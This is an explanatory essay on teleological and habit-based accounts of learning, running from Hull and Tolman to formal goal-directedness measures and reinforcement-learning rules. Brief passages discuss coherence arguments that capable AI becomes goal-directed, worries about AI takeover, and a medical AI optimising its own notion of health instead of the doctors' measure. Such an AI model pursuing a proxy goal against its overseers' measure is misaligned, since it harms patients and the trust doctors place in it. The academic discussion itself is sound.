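# Teleological and non-teleological accounts of learning: end goals, drives and habits

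## What it means to explain behaviour by its goal

A teleological account of behaviour (from the Greek *telos*, an end) explains what an animal or machine does by the end it is trying to reach. A non-teleological account explains the same behaviour by causes already present: the stimuli that reach the animal or machine, its internal condition, and the traces of past training. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have debated the two accounts for about a century, and engineers joined the debate once they could build machines that steer themselves and machines that learn.

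A mouse runs through a maze and reaches a piece of cheese. On the teleological account, the mouse represents the cheese and its location, wants the cheese, and turns left at the second junction because left leads there. On the non-teleological account, hunger makes the mouse active, and the sight of the second junction triggers a left turn because left turns there came shortly before food on earlier runs. The mouse need not represent the cheese while it runs. Both accounts fit the same path and speed, so watching and timing the run cannot show which is right.

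### Prediction, cause and history

People in this dispute often conflate three questions: which description best predicts the behaviour, whether a representation of the outcome inside the animal helps to cause the act, and what history produced the behaviour, whether evolution, training or a designer.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is a mistake to ask whether behaviour really stems from beliefs and desires. For Dennett, it is enough that treating an animal as if it had them helps researchers to study it. Formal measures of goal-directedness try to make that usefulness exact. But a useful description can be wrong about the mechanism. Predatory *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles, lose sight of their prey on the way, and seem to scan the ground before they set off, all of which looks like planning. Experiments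 that Okasha cites found that the spider instead follows a rule of thumb, picking its direction from moment to moment by whether it sees horizontal lines, and that this rule happens to lead it to the prey.

A thermostat is a simpler example of the same gap. Anyone who knows that it keeps the room at 20 degrees can predict what it will do in January and in July without knowing how it works. The position of its dial corresponds to 20 degrees, so the thermostat arguably represents its goal. But it has no representation of what its switch does. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep closing the switch as the room got colder. Its behaviour comes from an engineer's purpose rather than from learning.

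A bacterium that climbs a chemical gradient doesn't even have a dial to set its goal. The biologist Ernst Mayr still counted such movement as goal-directed, the goal being a region with more oxygen. Many swimming bacteria reach such regions by alternating straight runs with random turns, and by turning less often while conditions are improving. The cell compares current conditions with those a moment ago, but has no record of where the good region is, or that there is one. The behaviour is a product of natural selection, but what a behaviour homes in on may differ from what it evolved for. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day in response to light. Experimenters with lamps can show that the animals track light intensity, but selection probably favoured the movement for an advantage that goes along with light, such as escape from predators.

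A woman plans to catch a train to visit her brother, but stays at home after he phones to say he is away. Her plan depended on a represented outcome, seeing him, because she dropped it when that outcome was no longer possible, even though the station, the timetable and her travel habits had not changed. Yet her behaviour may be harder to predict from her goal than the thermostat's is from its setting. Okasha objects to theorists who define goal-directedness by persistence that people take up projects and drop them, or fail once and change their minds about what they want. So even the clearest cases of behaviour guided by a represented goal can be neither steady nor predictable.

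Evidence on one question therefore does little to answer the others. If we prove that food rewards trained the mouse, we learn about its history, but we still don't know whether it learned a chain of turns or something about where the cheese is.

### How an end can explain an act that comes before it

The cheese that a mouse will eat in ten seconds cannot make it run now, because causes come before their effects. The end may also never arrive. A mouse will run even if the experimenter has taken the cheese away, and a salmon will swim for its native stream even if the stream has dried up. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow thought this difficulty was the main reason for teleology's bad reputation. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they judged that scientists had rightly dismissed the idea that a cause could come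 after its effect, but had then abandoned the study of purpose along with it. A workable account must also allow that the system could have missed its goal, which Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, make a condition on any explanation by ends.

One standard reply is that a representation of the goal, which exists in the present, causes the behaviour. The woman goes to the station because she intends to see her brother, and she has that intention before she leaves the house and would have it even if he had moved away. Mayr gave a biological version of this reply using the word *teleonomy*, which Colin Pittendrigh introduced in 1958 and which distinguishes the goal-directedness of living things from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. For Mayr, a process is teleonomic when an evolved programme guides it towards an endpoint. The programme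 exists before the process begins, so nothing has to act backwards in time. Okasha doubts that such a programme exists, because genes respond too readily to their surroundings to serve as a fixed set of instructions. He would keep the more general idea that a process is goal-directed when an inner state represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. Such a state need not be conscious, but it is doubtful whether one exists in every case that biologists call goal-directed, such as a tadpole growing into a frog.

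The other standard reply does without a representation of the goal. Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, argued that an act which seems to aim at a consequence exists because similar consequences followed such acts in the past. A species has eyes because some ancestors, through variation, saw better and left more offspring, not in order that its members may see better. Operant conditioning, in which events that follow a response strengthen it, works the same way within one lifetime. "Only past consequences figure in selection," he wrote. He also denied that the animal must store its history and look it up. In his view, past rewards changed people, who now behave as changed people without consulting copies of those rewards. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) lists the charge that behaviourism has no place for intention or purpose among the things commonly and, in his view, wrongly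 said about it.

Skinner's reply answers the question about history well, but the question about causes less well. Selection has to change something in the animal, and the result might be a stock of responses or a capacity to represent outcomes and choose among them. Skinner conceded in 1981 that the physical basis of operant conditioning had yet to be discovered. The two possibilities differ in how well the animal would cope with change. Skinner observed that evolved behaviour worked well only in conditions much like those that selected it, and the same is probably true of a stock of trained responses. An animal that represents its ends could do better in new conditions, at least where its representation is accurate.

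### One word, several meanings

Rosenblueth and colleagues saved the word "teleological" by redefining it, and their definition still causes confusion. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly running isn't directed to any final condition. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is governed by negative feedback, which means that signals from the goal correct it along the way, and the gap between the present state and the final state controls the output so as to close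 the gap. Teleological behaviour can be non-predictive, as when an amoeba follows a moving source, or predictive, as when a cat runs to where a mouse will be.

Hunger, on a simple view, works like the torpedo. When the body's reserves fall below some level, the shortfall makes the animal look for food and eat, and eating removes the shortfall. By the 1943 definition this is teleological behaviour. A drive theorist would call it the clearest example of non-teleological behaviour, because a present deficit causes it and the animal need not have a meal in mind. Conversely, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that no information about the frog's movements can alter the strike, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class it as non-teleological. The same would hold for a darts player who pictures the bullseye and throws, even though the throw has a very clear aim.

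Mayr objected that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but isn't what makes it goal-directed. Okasha adds that feedback alone cannot explain the behaviour of a salmon whose stream no longer exists, because the salmon receives no signals from it. The feedback view still has defenders. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs.

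Philosophers of action use "teleological" in another way. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, and asks what makes her liking lilies his reason for buying them. Butterfill's "Mentalist" appeals to what Ashwin believes, while the "Teleologist" appeals to the function of the act. On one version of the Teleologist's view, that function depends on history, and Ashwin buys the lilies because such gifts have, in the past, cheered up people who liked lilies. The Teleologist's view can therefore be quite close to Skinner's. Butterfill also shows that the two camps could agree in every case on which considerations explain an action and still disagree about why they explain it, so counting correct explanations would not decide between them.

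In the narrow sense used here, a teleological account explains behaviour by an end state that the agent represents and selects its actions to reach. A non-teleological account explains it by present stimuli, internal states and past reinforcement, without a represented end. A *goal* is a represented outcome whose current value to the agent helps determine what it does. For example, cheese is a goal for a mouse running to it only if the mouse would run differently after learning that the cheese had spoiled. A *drive* is a present internal state, such as hunger, that prompts behaviour and varies with the agent's condition. Its *set point* is the level of the internal variable that the drive acts to restore. Feedback around a set point is not enough to count as having a goal in this sense. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because of past repetition or reinforcement, regardless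 of the outcome's current value.

Two more terms are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program improves by trial and feedback. *Reward* is the signal or event that a learning rule uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The definition doesn't require the agent to want the reward, so cheese can be a reward without being a goal. A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that an agent follows. The mouse's policy specifies what it does at each junction, and is compatible with any explanation of why it does so.

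### Hull and Tolman

In American psychology the two accounts became rival research programmes, under Clark Hull at Yale and Edward Tolman at Berkeley. Hull accepted purpose but wanted to derive it from habit. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), he asked how an organism can react to an event that does not yet exist, and answered that an internal stimulus can stand in for it. Each movement an animal makes produces sensations, which become linked to the next movement, and in time the series can run by itself, ahead of the events that first produced it. Hunger cramps persist throughout the series, so they become linked to every step, including the last. In Hull's example, the sensation from the step just made pulls towards the next step with a strength of 2 and hunger adds another 2, while hunger alone pulls towards the final step with a strength of 5. Because the pull towards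 the final step is stronger, the animal goes straight to it and skips the needless steps between. This looks like foresight, but the mechanism contains only associations of different strengths.

In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) accepted that organisms strive for goals and set out to prove it from six postulates about stimulus and response. His explanation centres on the "fractional anticipatory goal reaction", a small part of the response to food that begins early in the animal's run towards it. The sensations this reaction produces help to trigger the acts that lead to food. Hull believed the reaction was the physical basis of expectation and purpose. It closely resembles a represented goal, but it works as one more stimulus, whose influence on behaviour depends on past reinforcement. Hull later put drive and habit into an equation for the strength of a response.

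Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits Tolman with being the first to see that understanding animal behaviour requires experiments on purpose and knowledge themselves. A review of Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) reports that he defined purpose as persistence together with "docility", or teachableness, which even the single-celled *Paramecium* can show. Ormrod (2008) contrasts Hull's view that a reinforcer strengthens the response before it with Tolman's view that the expectation of a reinforcer affects the response that follows. Tolman concluded from his maze experiments that rats acquire something like a map.

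Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disagrees with most later writers, who think Tolman meant the map as a literal inner representation and regard him as the founder of the cognitive view. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining twelve years of his life, and he continued to call his theoretical concepts aids to thinking. If Delmore is right, Tolman left the question about inner causes more open than his admirers suppose, although his experiments are relevant to it however he interpreted them.

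### Two contrasts that do not decide the matter

Whether an agent represents its ends is a separate question from whether those ends are fixed or changing, and from whether they are distant or immediate. People often confuse these questions by picturing the teleological agent as having a single distant aim and the non-teleological agent as living from moment to moment.

How steadily something is pursued is not evidence of whether a represented goal guides the behaviour. A person can vividly represent an end and give it up within hours, while a thermostat can keep the same set point for years without representing anything as a goal. Distance alone is not enough evidence either. A swallow may fly thousands of kilometres south without having a destination in mind, while a mouse may well represent a crumb on the far side of one small barrier. Drives and represented goals can also work together,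 as when hunger makes cheese valuable and the mouse uses its knowledge of the maze to choose a route.

### How to tell the accounts apart

When watching a trained mouse cannot show whether it is running for a goal, an intervention may. One intervention, called outcome devaluation, changes the value of the outcome. The experimenter trains the mouse to run through a maze for cheese, then makes it ill after it eats cheese in its home cage, until it refuses cheese. The experimenter then puts it back in the maze with nothing at the end. If the cheese is a goal, the mouse should run less on the very first trial. If the run is a habit, or if general hunger drives a trained sequence of turns, the mouse should run as before. The goal box has to be empty because finding the devalued cheese there a few times would weaken a habit too. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson made sensitivity to outcome devaluation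 part of the definition of goal-directed action. In his terms, a rat that still presses a lever for food it no longer wants is acting from habit.

Another intervention is to block the animal's usual means of reaching the goal. A mouse that knows where the cheese is should pick a sensible detour when it finds the familiar alley closed. But Hull's system also predicts that a blocked animal will vary its behaviour, because repeated failure weakens the dominant response until another takes over. The first attempt distinguishes the accounts, because trial and error has not yet had time to produce a good route. Even then, the *Portia* spider shows that a good detour can come from a simple rule. Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn when its action no longer produces the outcome and a different action does. Okasha thinks this is too strict, because an animal might act from something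 like belief and desire without being able to track such causal changes, and expects that interpreting the results will always require some judgement.

The experimenter can also change the animal's internal state. Feeding the mouse before the run does little to separate drive accounts from goal accounts, because both predict a slower mouse, either because its hunger has gone or because the cheese is now worth less to it. Only a strict habit should be unaffected. Switching the mouse from one need to another is a sharper test. The mouse first comes across water in a side alley on days when it is not thirsty, and the experimenter later makes it thirsty. Since it has never had a drink there to reinforce the turn, a theory of drives and reinforced responses offers no particular reason to expect it to take that alley. A mouse that represents where the water is should go there at once.

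## Formal analysis: when calling behaviour goal-directed says something

An intervention can count against a goal account only if that account rules out some of the possible results. Decision theorists represent an agent's goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Without further restrictions, the claim that an agent does this rules out no behaviour, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

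### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any policy π that fixes one action for every history of things seen and done so far. Then define a utility function U over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one that π picks at that point; U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, the highest value, and an agent that ever departs from π gets 0, so π maximises U. The proof uses no facts about π, so it applies equally to a mouse that runs to the cheese, one that flees from it and one that spins on the spot. For policies that involve chance, a utility function that is zero everywhere is enough, because it makes all actions equally good. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that this zero function is consistent with every system whose outputs an observer treats as decisions. They add that, by the same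 loose standard, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

Nobody could use U to predict anything, since writing it down requires knowing the whole policy beforehand.

### Does coherence imply goals?

The construction matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, can make three swaps and end up with the original drink and three pennies less. Coherence arguments use cases like this to show that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will lose things it values for no gain. Some writers on AI safety inferred that very capable AI systems would be goal-directed, because they would have removed any inconsistencies that could be exploited.

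Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs an objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, yet nobody would say it was pursuing a goal. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home needn't have circular preferences, since she may have wanted a few days in Paris. If agents can have preferences over whole histories, an observer can never show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent. Coherence alone therefore doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Shah did not deny that people might build goal-directed AI for other reasons.

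One reply is to let utility depend only on outcomes. Suppose an experimenter puts cheese in the left or right arm of a maze, and the mouse sees where it is and turns one way. The mouse has four fixed policies: always left, always right, towards the cheese, and away from it. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, a preference for cheese fits only turning towards it, and a preference for no cheese fits only turning away. A mouse that always turns left can't be maximising either. With ten distinguishable situations, each with one turn that leads to cheese, there are 1,024 fixed policies, and only two of them fit a preference for or against cheese. A simple utility function over outcomes therefore excludes nearly every policy. But the restriction to outcomes is an extra premise that coherence arguments don't supply, though training that scores a system by its results might.

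Grace replies that coherence concerns the fit between a system's behaviour and what goes on inside it. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. A system with conflicting preferences may similarly come under pressure to change, from its own reasoning, its makers or its competitors, even if some odd utility function fits everything it has done so far. Grace guesses that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed, because conflict wastes effort, but she allows that the pressure may not exist for a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways. Her reply therefore assumes that the system has something like preferences inside it, which its behaviour alone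 did not establish.

In another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that models the world and a utility function over twitches, and it is shorter, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this definition. Predicting a chess program, by contrast, is far easier by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code on paper. Shah answered that, as a reason to fear AI, this proves too much, because many people without technical training do best by treating their laptop as if it wanted something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection doesn't damage the definition, since a system can be goal-directed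 without being dangerous, as a mouse is.

### Agents and devices

Fernandez's proposal is close to Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by asking what a rational agent with suitable beliefs and desires would do. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics and the thing's make-up, and with the design stance, in which we predict from what the thing's designer built it to do.

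In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between the intentional and physical stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, since wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks moves with a network that would take a huge list of weights to describe as a device, but only "it wants to win" to describe as an agent.

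They start with equal odds that a system is an agent or a device and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability of the observed behaviour across a set of agent hypotheses, and D is the same average across a set of device hypotheses. Both averages can give more weight to simpler hypotheses.

In a small example based on their formulas, a mouse makes ten choices, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right, and gets the cheese every time. The agent hypothesis is that the mouse seeks the cheese and errs at some unknown rate. Averaged over all possible error rates, the ten choices have a probability of 1/11. The device hypothesis is that the mouse has one unknown tendency to turn left when the cheese is on the left, and a separate one when it is on the right. This gives a probability of 1/6 for each set of five choices, and so 1/36 for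 all ten. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.77. If the mouse had turned left all ten times, the probability of its choices would be 1/2,772 under the agent hypothesis and still 1/36 under the device hypothesis. The probability that it is an agent would then be about 0.01.

Suppose the ten choices come from ten different situations, and the mouse again gets the cheese each time. Under the device hypothesis, the mouse would need a separate tendency for each situation, so D drops to 1/1,024 and the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.99. Success in varied situations is much stronger evidence of a goal than repeated success in a single situation.

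The results depend on how the observer weights the hypotheses. If only the length of a description counts, a device description can contain a general-purpose planner plus a goal, so it is never much longer than a description of the system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow computations as well. But the planning in the agent hypotheses isn't penalised, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer. They also think the intentional stance applies to AlphaGo's network even when it reacts to the board without searching ahead, so "agent" in their sense doesn't imply a represented goal in the narrow sense used here.

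### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a particular goal helps to predict behaviour. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of randomness. For each level of success that an agent could have at a goal, they take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in every other respect. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the agent and compare it with random guessing:

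MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a choice, s is what the agent observes when making it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the agent's choices, E averages over what the agent actually tends to do, and q ranges over the maximally random policies for the goal.

Their example is a mouse that makes one choice, to go left or right, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each policy q then goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β is 0 for a mouse that tosses a coin and infinite for one that never errs. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the best q has the same probability, and the formula reduces to

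MEG = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, a mouse at 75 per cent scores 0.693 − 0.216 − 0.347 = 0.13.

| Choices towards the cheese | Average log-probability, best goal model | Average log-probability, random guess | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.56 | −0.69 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that gets the cheese three times in four therefore has less than a fifth of the maximum score. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which is an advantage over earlier methods. Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always getting the cheese and always avoiding it are both unlikely to be accidents, but they mention that one could make the score for avoidance negative.

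A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 with respect to the cheese because it gets the cheese on only half the trials. A measure of goal-directedness should treat a fixed habit this way. The measure is less good at distinguishing between mixed behaviours. A mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left, but chooses at random when it is on the right, scores 0.13, the same as a mouse that errs at random on a quarter of all trials.

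The triviality problem returns if the target is badly chosen. The left-turning mouse scores the full 0.69 if we measure its goal-directedness towards its own movements rather than the cheese, and so does any agent with a fixed policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over things other than the actions, and warn that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

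They also tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal area from one square to four and gave the agent the best policy for each size. Its score for the enlarged goal fell, because many policies reach an easy goal by chance. But the score stayed high when the program searched for the goal that fitted best. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares described its behaviour better.

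### Missing cheese, black holes and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to the measure. One is that if there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese as well as possible. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero whenever the agent's choices can't affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but respond that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. Zero is the right score for all of them on a measure of evidence, and it doesn't imply that the mouse has no desire for cheese. When psychologists test a mouse with an empty goal box, they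 need to measure its pursuit of the box, because its score for pursuing the absent cheese will be zero.

In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that the result depends on how one models the case. If both directions lead to outcomes of equal utility, the formula gives zero again. If utility instead depended on how soon the mouse fell in, the result might differ, but that would be a different goal.

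The measure does not solve the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or only to claim the cheese for later. If these goals would lead to the same choices in every situation observed, they get the same score. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to think of the possible goals beforehand and create situations in which they would lead to different choices, for instance by offering a different cheese.

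The measure also does not solve the problem of several agents, because it treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, where each can watch the other. If one mouse sees its rival move away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Treating the rival as part of a fixed environment may be good enough if its habits are stable, but not if each mouse keeps adapting to the other. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

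Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues argue similarly that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, including where one draws its boundary and which goals one counts as meaningful. The scores do depend on such choices, but they aren't arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the variables and the candidate goals will compute the same score for the same mouse.

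### From one environment to another

A more serious difficulty is predicting what an agent will do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent always does what it believes will maximise its utility, that the observer knows what that utility is, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. Even under these generous assumptions, the agent's behaviour in that environment may not determine what it will do elsewhere.

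Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the population it knows, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so it chooses B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Forty per cent of the original patients had that level naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far. In one, B would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent. In the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

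They prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the patients who naturally had the fixed blood pressure and recovered on B made up 40 per cent of the population, so the AI must expect B to work for at least that many. The equivalent figure for A is 20 per cent, but the data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the AI might expect A to work for as many as 80 per cent. To rule out A, the guaranteed success rate of B would have to exceed the best possible rate for A, and it falls short by 40 percentage points. The gap narrows if the new conditions were already common in the old environment, or if the observer has watched the agent in several environments. If the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

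Uncertainty about the goal makes this worse. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that optimises its own notion of health instead of the doctors' measure. If the relation between the two is unknown, the AI's behaviour doesn't constrain predictions at all. If they agree in at least 90 per cent of the cases that the doctors count as healthy, behaviour still constrains predictions somewhat, but the shortfall for ruling out A grows from 0.4 to 0.64. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can't show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decisions are fair.

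More observation of the same kind won't remove these limits, but experiments may. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the ideal size for slowing the water in a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if someone widened the pipe.

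### Goals from a history of learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin identifies a system's goals by how it came to behave as it does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an agent is something that has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings through an internal state that indicates this feature. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets counts as an agent under this theory. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, would also count, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

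AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the program compares its output for each picture with the correct label and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN receives the next screen, which its move has helped to produce, and any change in the score, but not the correct move. Its learning rule credits later points to the moves that made them possible, so it can learn a move that gains nothing immediately. On Butlin's "instrumental view", a system is an agent if it has learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive to how they affect later inputs and that works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode.

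This view has surprising consequences. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not one either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. DQN remains an agent after its engineers switch off learning. But a second network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move would not be an agent, even though the two play identically. Butlin also denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, since their outputs during this training don't affect what they read next. He allows that training over sequences of outputs could change this.

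If two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they are agents, then agency in Butlin's sense depends on their history, and a test of present behaviour can't detect it. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the theory. Another problem is that the copy might have to learn much the same computations as DQN to match it on screens new to both networks, and it would then be odd to say that only one of them has goals.

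Butlin's goals are also not goals in the narrow sense used here. DQN selects moves by stored estimates of their worth. With learning switched off, it would keep making the same moves even if points became worthless, as happens with a habit. Reinforcement learning can also produce programs that choose actions by predicting their results, and Butlin counts both kinds of program as agents.

### One policy, two mechanisms

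One mouse might plan its route from a map of the maze, while another looks up each turn in a table that gives the same answers. Any measure that takes only the policy and the environment as input must give both mice the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour, if researchers learn how to do it.

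Looking for goals inside a system is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no distinctive signature inside a system, since many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. But these networks only sorted points into classes, and raw weights are hard to interpret, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems that plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with readings of a model's internal activity for this reason.

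Unlike the map, the table can become too large for any animal to fill by trial and error. A table with a row for every possible sequence of thirty left-or-right cues would need more than a billion rows. A mouse that responds sensibly to a change it has never encountered is therefore unlikely to be using such a table, although it may be using a simple rule that happens to cover the new case, as *Portia* spiders do.

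## Computational models: how goals, habits and drives produce learning

A mouse that looks up each turn in a table has learned something different from a mouse that plans from a map. A learning rule is an equation for how one experience changes what an animal stores. Combined with a rule for choosing actions, it gives exact predictions about what the animal will do when an experimenter changes the value of the food.

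Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a lever that drops a pellet into a tray, then to put its nose in the tray and eat. Later the experimenter feeds the rat until it refuses more pellets, then returns it to the lever, now disconnected. This is outcome devaluation again, and the first press is the informative response.

### Thorndike and Hull

Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect: satisfaction after a response strengthens the bond between the situation and that response. Thorndike stated the law in words. A simple version as an equation is

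B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + α r

B is the strength of the bond between a situation s (the sight of the lever) and an action a (pressing), r is how satisfying the result was, and α, the learning rate, sets how much one experience counts. The arrow means the new value replaces the old one. The pellet affects B only when the rat eats it, and B contains no information about whether food or water strengthened the bond. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that Tolman's theory, by contrast, predicts that the rat will press less once it no longer wants the food.

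Hull added the animal's condition:

E = H × D

In Hull's model, E = H × D, where E is the tendency to respond, H is habit strength and D is drive. Habit strength rises towards a ceiling as rewarded responses accumulate. If each rewarded press closes a tenth of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 1, twenty presses give a rat H = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. With a drive of 4, E is about 3.5. If hunger is the rat's only need, a full stomach reduces D, and therefore E, to 0. H stays the same, so the rat will press again when it is hungry, without relearning. Hull treated drive as general, with every need adding to it, so a rat that is full but thirsty should still have some tendency to press for food.

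### Stored values and prediction errors

The equation for Thorndike's law lets a bond grow without limit, even when the rat fully expects the reward. It also gives no credit to the press itself, because the food comes only when the rat goes to the tray. Model-free learning, a family of methods from reinforcement learning, corrects both faults by storing an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each step the rat updates it:

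δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

The prediction error δ is the difference between what the rat got and what it expected. What it got is the immediate reward r plus the value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

In this example, a pellet is worth 1, α = 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On the first rewarded trial, pressing puts a pellet in the tray, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because the rat has not yet learned that a pellet in the tray is worth anything. Entering the tray then produces food, so δ is 1 and the value of entering rises to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing leads to a situation worth 0.5, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25. After four trials, pressing is worth 0.69 and entering 0.94, and both approach 1 with more training.

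Softmax, a common rule for turning values into behaviour, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β makes the rat choose the higher-valued action more consistently. If pressing is worth 1, resting is worth 0 and β is 3, the rat presses 95 per cent of the time.

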